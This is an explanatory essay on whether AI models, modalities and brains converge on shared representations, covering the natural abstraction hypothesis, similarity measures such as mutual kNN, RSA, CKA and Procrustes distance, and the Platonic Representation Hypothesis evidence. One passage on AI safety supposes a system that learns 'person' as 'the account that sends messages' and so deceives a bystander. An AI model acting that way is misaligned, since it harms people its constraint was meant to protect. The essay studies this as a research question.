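# Representational convergence across AI models, modalities and brains as a test of observer-independent abstractions

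## What similar representations are supposed to show about abstractions and boundaries

Representational convergence occurs when separately trained systems encode the same things in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger or more capable. Researchers look for it by comparing the internal states of AI models with each other and with recordings of brain activity. The results bear on the philosophical question of natural kinds: whether the categories people use belong to the world, so that any capable learner would find them, or mainly to people.

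People treat a cat as one thing with a boundary that includes its fur but not the cushion underneath. They also treat it as the same cat when it walks behind a sofa and comes out the other side. They treat each other this way too, and even firms, although a firm has no skin and can replace its staff, offices and owners while remaining, for most purposes, the same firm. Would a learner with very different senses, training and aims draw the same boundaries? Most readers will probably expect so for the cat and feel less sure about the firm.

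### Representations, abstractions and boundaries

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers that a model or brain area uses to encode one input. When an image model processes a photograph of a cat, each of its layers produces such a list, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. In a brain, the list consists of the responses of the recorded neurons. A single number may not mean anything to a person, but researchers can compare how the lists are arranged in different systems, such as whether those for cat pictures are close to each other, fairly close to those for dog pictures, and far from those for lorry pictures.

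An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops detail and keeps what is useful for predicting other things. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer who wants to know how hard it will push on a piston needs only a few quantities such as temperature and volume. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher who works on formalising the idea, puts the general case in terms of distance. Let X be the full state of some chunk of the world and Y the state of something far away from it. A function f is then a good abstraction of X when

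P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

and f(X) contains far fewer numbers than X. Whoever knows the summary predicts Y about as well as someone who knows every detail, because noise in everything that lies between X and Y has washed the rest out. The function f takes only X as its input, so the same summary has to serve for many different Ys. An astronomer who treats a star as a point with a mass can use that simplification for every planet that orbits it. The hope of agreement between unlike learners starts here, since learners that care about different Ys still have reason to keep the same f(X).

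A boundary is the line a learner draws between one thing, category or agent and the rest of the world. Someone has to choose a chunk of the world before summarising it. Wentworth, in a short summary hosted by the Topos Institute, makes this choice part of the empirical claim, which is that people can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional, meaning that they need few numbers. Suppose someone treated the front half of a cat and half a cushion as one object. Nearly everything the front half does depends on the back half, which is outside this boundary, so no short summary of the object's surroundings would be enough to predict what the object does. If the boundary is the cat's skin, most of that dependence falls inside it.

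In this literature, an observer is anything that takes in signals and builds representations from them. An abstraction is observer-independent if learners with different sensors, data, architectures and goals find it because of how the world is. Observers can also agree because somebody built them alike, but that kind of agreement is weak evidence about the world.

Model scale means the size of a model, its training data and its training compute, not the size of the things observed. Granularity means how fine the distinctions tested in a comparison are, from coarse ones like cats versus lorries to fine ones like Siamese versus Burmese cats. As model scale increases, two models could become more alike in how they separate cats from lorries but still differ in how they separate cat breeds.

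### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are low-dimensional summaries of the kind just described, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. He splits it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners learn and use approximately the same summaries. (The word also has a narrower sense, the measured rise in similarity with which this section opened. The measured rise is evidence for Wentworth's claim and should not be confused with it.)

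These claims can fail separately. The world might abstract well even if some human concepts track something else. For example, "justice" may depend more on human social instincts than "tree" does. Models might also agree with one another but not with people. So it helps to ask separately whether models agree with each other, whether they agree with people, and whether the structure of the world explains any agreement.

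Comparisons of trained networks give only indirect evidence on the last of these. Wentworth's plan for a test was to simulate a physical system in detail, calculate what information survives at a distance, and check whether people recognise the result. Only then would a researcher train learners on the simulation and look for the same summaries inside them. Studies of representational similarity don't include this calculation. Nobody derives the correct summary of a cat from the physics of fur and cushions, so researchers have no independent answer to check the models against, and they infer the cause of the agreement they observe.

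The hypothesis also has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form holds that useful abstractions, meaning good low-dimensional summaries of the world, exist and that a capable learner will find some of them. The stronger form holds that these abstractions are unique, so everyone who summarises well ends up with the same ones. Traditional Pacific navigators followed a voyage by picturing a third, "reference" island and tracking how it moved against the stars, whereas modern navigators plot their position on a chart seen from above. Both methods work, yet people trained in one have had great difficulty understanding the other. This counts against the stronger form but not the weaker one.

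Uniqueness can fail even when two learners have the same information. For example, one learner might store a spinning gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T, while another stores ωT and ω/T. The second pair loses no information, since multiplying the two numbers gives ω² and dividing them gives T². Predictions from the two pairs can be equally good, but someone looking for a number that represents temperature would not find one in the second pair.

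Wentworth replies to such worries that the available abstractions form a discrete set. A mind may lack the concept of a tree, as someone who has never met snow lacks the concept of snow, but on his view it will not hold a concept that is almost but not quite "tree". Different learners may then have different concepts, but all of them come from the same fixed set. This version allows for the navigators and rules out the blended gear, and it is a considerably stronger claim than that good summaries exist. To supply part of the missing support, Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved a theorem about "natural latents", which are summaries that carry over between learners with different models of the same data.

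### Why AI safety researchers care

Constraints on AI systems are usually stated using concepts such as "person". Suppose that developers train a system never to deceive a person. In training, every person it deals with is typing into a chat window, so the system might learn a category closer to "the account that sends messages". The two categories cover the same cases during training. But if the system later writes to a bystander who has no account, the constraint as the system learned it doesn't cover that person.

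If the boundary around "person" exists independently of observers, and the alternatives are few and far apart, a modest number of examples should be enough to pick out the intended concept. Researchers could also look for human concepts inside a model with some confidence of finding them. Under the weaker form of the hypothesis, the human concept is probably among the useful ones, but researchers would still have to locate it. In either case, sharing a concept with humans does not make a system care about what the concept refers to. Wentworth claims only that the things people value are natural abstractions, and leaves open whether human values are.

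"Agent" is a harder concept than "person", and Wentworth started with it, as he explained to Filan (2022) in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions. The cell uses a simple mechanism, tracking the sugar concentration over time and swimming on while it rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists can write this down as a dynamical system, but Wentworth said they lack a way to recover from those dynamics the goals and world model they attribute to the cell.

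Wentworth's second example was financial markets. Certain theorems suggest that a trader whom nobody can exploit for free money must act as if maximising a single utility function. An ideal market cannot be exploited either, yet it has no such function, because the prices at which it will trade depend on how it reached its present holdings. In Wentworth's illustration, a market goes from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. After one sequence of trades it is willing to swap the shares one for one, and after another, two for one, because the two sequences distribute wealth differently among the traders. Applying a rule that mentions agents requires deciding whether such a market is one agent, many or none, and intuition gives no clear answer.

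In the interview, Wentworth also distinguished abstraction, which he sees as mostly about the structure of the world, from the internal organisation of a learner, which selection or training produces. The use of representational evidence depends on this distinction. Because the two are separate, the claim that a learner's internal organisation comes to reflect the structure of the world could turn out to be false.

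### The test and its gaps

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* raises the question of what pattern of agreement would count for or against the hypothesis. It argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. Its example is a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6 by 6 grid and flips pixels between black and white. System A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B earns them for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4 by 4 square. Both see the whole grid, and both have to keep their programs short, so neither can store a separate instruction for every pixel. The essay predicts that A will form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and that B will form "rim" and "middle".

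The example is stronger than the essay makes it. The inner square holds 16 of the 36 pixels and 8 of the 18 in the top half, which is four ninths in both cases. Knowing which side of A's line a pixel falls on therefore gives no information about which side of B's line it falls on. Two competent players of the same game, with the same sensors, could divide the same world in statistically independent ways.

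A defender of the hypothesis, replying beneath the essay, did not accept this thought experiment as evidence against it. The defender wrote that learners must share an environment but need not share sensors, goals or constraints. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both as their capabilities grew. On this account, a lack of agreement between learners with different goals would be one of the most canonical findings that could falsify the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general capabilities and the learners acquire them. A 36-pixel game does not reward such capabilities. Learners are expected to agree because one that does without natural abstractions may need exponentially more computation or data. Another reader added that if A and B played on one board, A would have to learn B's categories in order to predict B's moves. The same could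 hold for AI systems that have to predict people.

The proviso about capability could become an excuse, since any failure to agree can be blamed on learners that were not capable enough. Tracking similarity against an independent measure of capability or model scale makes this excuse harder to use. If boundaries belong to the world and finding them helps learners, then separately trained systems should grow more alike as they improve, including systems with different sensors, such as a model trained only on images and one trained only on text. A flat or falling trend would count against the hypothesis. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists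 their paper among the outputs relevant to Wentworth's agenda.

How much would a rising trend prove? Write H for the hypothesis that boundaries belong to the world and E for the observed rise in similarity. By Bayes' rule,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

How strongly the rise supports the hypothesis depends heavily on how probable the rise would be if the hypothesis were false. If the rise had a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.8 without it (invented figures), observing it would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by only 1.125.

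The similarity measure itself could make the denominator large. Different models produce lists of different lengths with no common axes, so comparing them requires a score that ignores those differences. Such scores can be well above zero for unrelated systems, and they can change with the size of the representations. A rise in the score might therefore be partly due to larger models having longer lists.

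Models may also develop similar representations for reasons other than the structure of the world, since they train on overlapping collections of text and pictures with similar architectures and objectives. Much of that data already reflects boundaries that people have drawn. For example, a photographer centered a cat in the frame, and somebody captioned the picture "cat". A model that learns to separate the cat from the cushion may have learned this from the photographer's choices as much as from the cat.

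Even if the world did cause all the similarity seen so far, that similarity might stop growing once systems pass human ability, which is where the safety argument needs it most. Physicists kept the concepts of classical mechanics for everyday objects but had to adopt very different ones to predict atoms, and a learner that predicts better than people do may make shifts that people have not. The grid game also suggests that part of the pressure to summarise comes from limited memory and computation, so a system with far more of both might keep details that people have to throw away. The defender answered that doing without natural abstractions is so inefficient that practically all highly capable systems will use them. But nobody has worked out how inefficient it would be for the abstractions that matter most in a safety constraint, such as "person".

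## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Any test of convergence needs a score for how alike two representations are. A model represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer. Comparing two models' lists entry by entry fails even if the models do exactly the same thing, because neurons have no standard order. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network gives the same outputs as before, but its lists no longer match the old ones. Two models' lists may also differ in length.

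Rotation causes the same problem. Suppose a layer with two neurons encodes a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a lorry as (−2, 0). Rotating all three points by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), (−1, 2) and (0, −2). Every number has changed, but the cat is still 1 unit from the dog and about 5.1 units from the lorry.

Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges the same set of items. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, however many neurons a model has, so 1,000 pictures give 499,500 distances whether the model is small or large. In the formulas below, X is one model's table of numbers, with a row for each item and a column for each neuron. Y is the other model's table, with the items in the same order.

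### Which differences to ignore

A good similarity score should treat equivalent representations as identical and tell all others apart, so researchers have to decide what counts as equivalent. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty measures, lists the usual choices. Almost all researchers ignore the order of the neurons, and most also ignore rotations, reflections and uniform scaling (multiplying every number by the same factor). But in some word embeddings each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would destroy that meaning.

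Researchers disagree more about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, because such a map may stretch some directions much more than others and so change distances. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring these maps because the next layer of a network could undo any of them without affecting the output. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method that finds the best-correlated combinations of neurons in two systems, ignores them.

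Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as test items, which are common in image networks. For example, with three neurons and three test items, each item is represented by a list of three activations. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, an invertible linear map can turn the three lists into any other three lists of that kind. A model that puts the cat beside the dog would therefore get the same score against any third model as one that puts the cat beside the lorry.

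Their other objection is that networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar principal components (the directions along which the items vary most), at least for the largest ones. The relative amount of variation along each direction therefore carries information, and a score that stays the same under every invertible linear map loses that information. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, add the example of batch normalisation, a common step that rescales neurons' activity. It is an invertible linear map, but it changes how a network behaves.

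Mutual information, the amount of information one representation contains about the other, goes further and is unaffected by any invertible change, linear or not. By that standard, the two gear learners from the previous section would count as the same, although only one has a number for temperature. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for a related reason. In a fully invertible network, any two layers share all the information in the input, so every comparison gives the same answer.

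### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, based their main results on mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mutual kNN. The researcher picks a number k, finds the k items closest to item i in each model, and counts how many items appear in both sets. Dividing by k gives a share for item i, and averaging over all n items gives the score:

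mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of item i's neighbours in X, and the bars mean "number of items in". Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 items. The score depends only on which items are neighbours, so a photograph with the same ten neighbours in both models contributes 1, even if the models place them at different distances or rank them differently. Rotation, uniform scaling and any other transformation that preserves each item's neighbours leave the score unchanged, but a general linear map can change it.

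Huh and colleagues wanted this tolerance because, they argued, the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. A variant called Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours in the two sets. With five shared neighbours out of ten, mutual kNN is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33, so scores from the two can't be compared directly.

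### RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species without matching up their neurons. For each system, they compute the distance between every pair of items and write the distances out in a fixed order, as lists d_X and d_Y. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = corr(d_X, d_Y)

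Pearson's correlation depends on the sizes of the distances, though not on their overall scale or offset. Spearman's correlation replaces each distance with its rank, so it depends only on their order. If each distance in one model were the square of the corresponding distance in the other, Spearman's correlation would be 1 and Pearson's would be lower.

With straight-line distances, rotating or uniformly scaling a representation leaves the RSA score unchanged, while a general linear map usually changes it. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed RSA in 2008, instead used one minus the correlation between two items' lists as the distance. Computing this involves subtracting each list's average over the neurons. A rotation can change that average, so it can also change the score in their version.

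Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two items is what one gets by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. In the common linear version, the researcher first subtracts each neuron's average over the items, then computes the inner product of every pair of items. This gives a table K for one model and a table L for the other, and the score is

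CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all i and j. It lies between 0 and 1. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, and a general linear map does not. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the numerator also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared inner products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Comparing how the models relate items therefore gives the same result as comparing their neurons pair by pair.

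CKA gives large inner products much more weight than small ones. In terms of principal components, it weights the agreement between a component of one representation and a component of the other by the product of the variances they explain. Two models that agree on a few dominant components can therefore score highly even if they differ on the rest.

### Procrustes distance and model stitching

For the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the researcher rotates or reflects one model's arrangement until it lies as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining gap. Writing Q for the rotation or reflection and ‖X‖² for the sum of the squared entries of X,

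d² = minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

where S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. The version with S also works when the lists have different lengths. Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to the same total size first, which makes d² run from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. Without that step, uniform scaling would change the result. The distance depends on the actual distances between items, and a linear map that stretches one direction more than another will change it.

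Model stitching starts from what networks can do. An engineer takes the first k layers of a network f and the later layers of a network g, and trains a single affine layer h (a linear map plus a constant) to join them:

f₁ → … → fₖ → h → gₖ₊₁ → … → gₘ

If the joined network performs well on a task, the two representations are compatible at that point. Because h can apply any linear map, linear differences between the representations have little effect on the result. Stitching tests whether the second half can use the first half's output, and doesn't depend directly on neighbours or distances. It is also directional, since f's early layers may work well with g's later layers even when g's early layers work badly with f's later layers.

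Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined image networks in this way. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, still worked well when joined to one trained on photographs of places, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Luca Moschella and colleagues later joined networks without training a connecting layer. They represented items in both networks by their similarities to other items, which let the first half of an English text model work with the second half of a French one.

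### Comparing models that never see the same input

All the scores above need both models to process the same items, but a vision model cannot read text and a language model that handles only text cannot take in a photograph. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Write xᵢ for picture i and yᵢ for its caption. The vision model gives one table of similarities and the language model another:

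K_img(i, j) = ⟨f_img(xᵢ), f_img(xⱼ)⟩  and  K_text(i, j) = ⟨f_text(yᵢ), f_text(yⱼ)⟩

where the angle brackets mean an inner product. Both tables have the same row and column numbers, so a researcher can compare them as if they came from one set of items. Suppose picture 5 shows a cat asleep on a sofa, and the vision model places pictures 17 and 40 closest to it. If the language model places captions 17 and 92 closest to caption 5, the models share one neighbour out of two. Neither model has received the other's kind of input. Brain recordings fit the same scheme when a person and a model view the same pictures.

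People pair the pictures with captions, though, and decide what each caption mentions. A caption may leave out much of the picture, which limits how closely the similarity tables could match even for perfect models. Huh and colleagues make the same point about touch, which conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

A language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher also has to reduce these to a single list for each caption. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens. When they used only the last token, they found no strong sign of similarity. They also compared many pairs of layers and kept the highest score, which raises scores for unrelated models too.

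### A worked example

For example, two models might each place two cats, two dogs and two lorries on a line. Model A puts the cats at 0 and 1, the dogs at 10 and 11, and the lorries at 100 and 101. Model B puts the cats in the same places, but the lorries at 10 and 11 and the dogs at 100 and 101.

With k = 1, each animal's or lorry's nearest neighbour is its partner in both models, so mutual kNN is 6/6 = 1.0. Shuffling the items at random would give k/(n − 1) = 0.2 on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives this formula.

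For RSA, there are 15 distances. The three within pairs are 1 in both models. The four between cats and dogs are 9, 10, 10 and 11 in model A and 99, 100, 100 and 101 in model B, and the four between cats and lorries do the reverse. The four between dogs and lorries lie between 89 and 91 in both models. The mean is about 53.5 in each case. Pearson's correlation multiplies each distance's deviation from the mean in A by its deviation in B and adds up the products:

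- within pairs: +8,279
- dogs to lorries: +5,317
- cats to dogs and cats to lorries: −16,179

The total is about −2,582 (the rounded terms add to −2,583). Dividing it by the sum of squared deviations, which is 29,822 for either model, gives −0.09. By this measure, the two models that agreed perfectly in the previous comparison have almost no similarity.

| Measure | What the score depends on | Changes that leave it the same | Score for A and B |
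|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | Identity of neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1.00 |
| RSA, Spearman | Order of distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.04 |
| RSA, Pearson | Sizes of distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | −0.09 |
| Linear CKA | Inner products, mostly the large ones | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.11 |
| Procrustes d² (0 is a perfect fit, 2 the worst) | Distances themselves | Rotation, and scaling after normalising | 1.33 |
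| Stitching | Performance of the joined network | Any invertible linear map | None, as the models have no later layers |

(The RSA rows assume straight-line distances.) Whether models A and B are similar depends on the measure. Both draw the same boundaries around cats, dogs and lorries, which might be what matters to someone interested in shared categories. But they arrange the categories differently, since model A puts dogs next to cats and model B puts lorries there.

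The mutual kNN score also depends on k. It is 0.5, 0.33, 0.75 and 1.0 for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score at k = 5 is meaningless, because with six items each item's five nearest neighbours are always the other five.

A difference between mutual kNN and CKA or RSA scores does not by itself show that models agree locally and disagree globally. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the measures differ in two ways. CKA and RSA cover all items rather than only nearby ones, and they compare how far apart items are rather than only which items are related. To separate these differences, they use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item, and calculate the share of links that appear in both models' trees. This score covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of the links.

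In the example, each tree has five links, three of which join the partners. Model A's other two links run from cats to dogs and from dogs to lorries, while model B's run from cats to lorries and from lorries to dogs. The dog–lorry link doesn't count as shared because it joins a different dog and a different lorry in each model. The trees therefore share three of their five links, an overlap of 0.6. The nearest-neighbour score was 1.0, so here the models differ in the larger arrangement even when lengths are ignored.

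### Testing the measures

To find out which similarity measures are reliable, researchers need cases where they already know whether two representations differ. Klabunde and colleagues explain that outputs can help identify such cases, because two networks that behave differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final classification step. Networks that give the same answers can still have quite different representations.

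Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network from different random starting points, then tested whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the same layer in another. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions, was correct 11.1% of the time. The measures differed much less on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and all did reasonably well.

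Passing this check doesn't show that CKA detects the differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. Their threshold for a noticeable difference was the typical distance between two copies of the model with different random starting points. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the representation as input, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative.

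CKA did not show a noticeable difference until 97% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). Procrustes distance showed one after about 85% had been removed, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA failed when the random starting point changed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies with different starting points than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

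CKA is weak at detecting changes in low-variance directions because its formula squares the variances. Suppose a representation has two independent directions with standard deviations of 10 and 3, and so variances of 100 and 9. The second direction holds about 8% of the total variance, but deleting it gives a CKA of 100² / (√(100² + 9²) × 100) = 0.996 between the original and what remains. If the first direction separated cats from lorries and the second separated Siamese from Burmese cats, losing the distinction between the breeds would barely lower CKA.

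Ding and colleagues then made the tests quantitative. They collected many versions of a model, took the most accurate as a reference, and checked whether versions at a greater measured distance from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would mean that distance and difference in accuracy put the versions in the same order.

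| What varied, and what the accuracy was on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer; probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning; sentences designed to defeat word-matching shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning; antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
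| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning; numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure. CKA was weaker on deleted components, and PWCCA was weaker on layers. The third row gives a reason to question whether a good measure should ignore random starting points, since different starting points led to real differences in behaviour, which the measures partly detected. None of the measures did well on the last two rows, or on image networks given corrupted pictures, where Procrustes scored 0.06 and CKA 0.04. Two networks can look alike on familiar inputs by any of these measures and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones, where predicting behaviour matters most for safety.

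Measures can disagree less on real data than they do on six invented items. Huh and colleagues found that most measures ranked pairs among 78 vision models similarly. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared models with people's brain responses to scenes and found that CKA and Pearson RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain areas, though CKA gave relatively higher scores to a higher visual area and lower ones to early visual areas.

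The choice of measure mattered more across modalities. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, found only a very weak trend even among models of the same kind, and then settled on mutual kNN, which compares nearest neighbours. Their reason for preferring it is sensible, but they chose it after seeing that CKA gave a weaker result. Benchmarks help little in judging that choice. Ding and colleagues did not test mutual kNN. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 measures using graph, language and vision models, but they compared models only within a single modality and left cross-modal comparisons, such as pictures with captions, to future work.

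## The evidence that vision and language models grow more alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues claimed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, training data and modalities differ. They treat a photograph and its caption as two partial records of the same events, so a model that only sees photographs and a model that only reads text should come to represent things in similar ways as each gets better at its own task. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know objects only by their shadows on the wall. In this analogy, the shadows are the training data.

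The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that capable networks represent things similarly, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak earlier called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that they do so because their shared representation reflects the world. The experiments in this section test the first claim. For the second, Huh and colleagues rely on an argument about training pressures and a proof for an idealised world, which a later section examines.

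Similarity between models is stronger evidence when the models had less in common to begin with. If two models trained on the same pictures grow more alike, they may just be getting better at learning the quirks of those pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and similarity between models trained on different kinds of data is better still. Research progressed roughly in that order.

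### Stitched networks and shared neurons

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, whose experiments the previous section describes. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it to test the Anna Karenina scenario. They measured how much the error rate rose when one network's early layers replaced another's. When two image networks differed only in their random starting points, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they joined. It rose by at most about 5 points when they joined a network trained on labelled photographs to networks trained without labels. It rose a lot when the early layers came from an untrained network, so the connecting layer alone can't explain the small increases in the other tests.

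CKA gave less clear results than stitching. In a smaller version of the comparison between training with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues argued that CKA counts every feature, including useless ones, whereas stitching depends only on the ones that matter for the task.

Their results on training data and network size are closer to the evidence required to support the Platonic hypothesis. A network trained on 10,000 pictures improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. A narrow network likewise improved when given a wide network's early layers, but the reverse swap did not improve the wide network. The stronger networks seem to have learned better versions of the weaker networks' features, rather than quite different ones that the weaker networks could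 not use. Even a network trained only to tell animals from objects had early layers about as good as those of a network trained on all ten classes. But these were all image networks, and the stitched pairs mostly shared an architecture.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) report that they could feed a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier position in another, through a connecting layer, and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer finds a representation that happens to give similar results, rather than recovering the one the second network expects. If so, a successful stitch shows that two representations are compatible, which is weaker than showing that they are similar.

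In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Luca Moschella and colleagues matched networks without training a layer to connect them. They described every item by its cosine similarity (a score that depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers) to each of a set of reference items, called anchors. The layer in the previous section encodes a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a lorry as (−2, 0). With the cat and the lorry as anchors, the dog becomes (0.99, −0.89). Rotating the layer leaves these two numbers the same, so networks that differ only by a rotation give the same description. Someone still has to supply matching anchors, which for an English and a French model could be sentences and their translations.

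Anchors have since been useful outside text and images. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, researchers there mapped seven models of how atoms interact into one space and found that the models organised atomic environments in similar ways, including trends across the periodic table. All seven work on the same kind of data, though, so this is again similarity within one modality.

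In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues ran 1,600 generated images through several vision models to look for individual neurons that matched across them. They kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. Some neurons had such a partner in every model compared.

A follow-up asked whether these shared neurons become more common as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models with language models, up to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with vision models, up to 5 billion. The number of shared neurons followed a power law,

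number shared = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fifty-fold increase. With α = 0.6, that means about ten times as many shared neurons, but their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. Larger networks can represent more of the important features with a separate neuron for each, and those neurons match across networks. But the number of less important features grows faster, and each network mixes them together in its own way. The result doesn't contradict a rise in mutual kNN, because two models can place the same items close together while spreading the information differently over their neurons. Larger models can therefore be more alike in how they arrange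 items even if their typical neurons are not more alike.

### Better vision models resemble each other more

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks, which ranged from natural photographs to specialised images. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Then they grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured how similar the representations were within each group, using mutual kNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365.

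Models that solved more tasks represented pictures more similarly. This fits the idea that only a few of the many possible ways to represent pictures work well.

However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competence. The collection has 17 vision transformers, some of them very large, and 61 ResNets, an older type of image network. One ResNet was untrained, and most of the others had learned from small or partly synthetic sets of images. The strongest models therefore probably share an architecture and large training sets of real photographs, which could explain some of the extra similarity between them.

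### Language models compared with vision models

Similarity between a vision model and a language model is harder to explain in this way, because they train on different forms of data. Earlier studies had found signs of it. Jack Merullo and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the pair to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Jerry Ngo and Yoon Kim found that models of sound also roughly match language models, up to a linear map. But researchers have to train these maps on paired examples, and the studies don't show whether the match improves as models grow.

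Huh and colleagues tested for that improvement directly. They applied the picture-and-caption method from the previous section to 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, using mutual kNN with k = 10. Quanta Magazine counts 11 language models, which came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes with five kinds of training:

- labelling photographs
- filling in hidden parts of a picture (MAE)
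- learning from pictures without labels (DINOv2)
- matching pictures with captions (CLIP)
- matching pictures with captions, followed by further training on labels

Each language model's score is 1 minus the number of bits per byte it needs to encode 4 million tokens of web text, so a model that predicts the text better scores higher.

The similarity between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with the language-modelling score. Better vision models were also closer to the language models. CLIP was the closest, but it had learned from captions, so its similarity is less surprising than that of models never trained on text. Further training on image labels made CLIP less similar to the language models.

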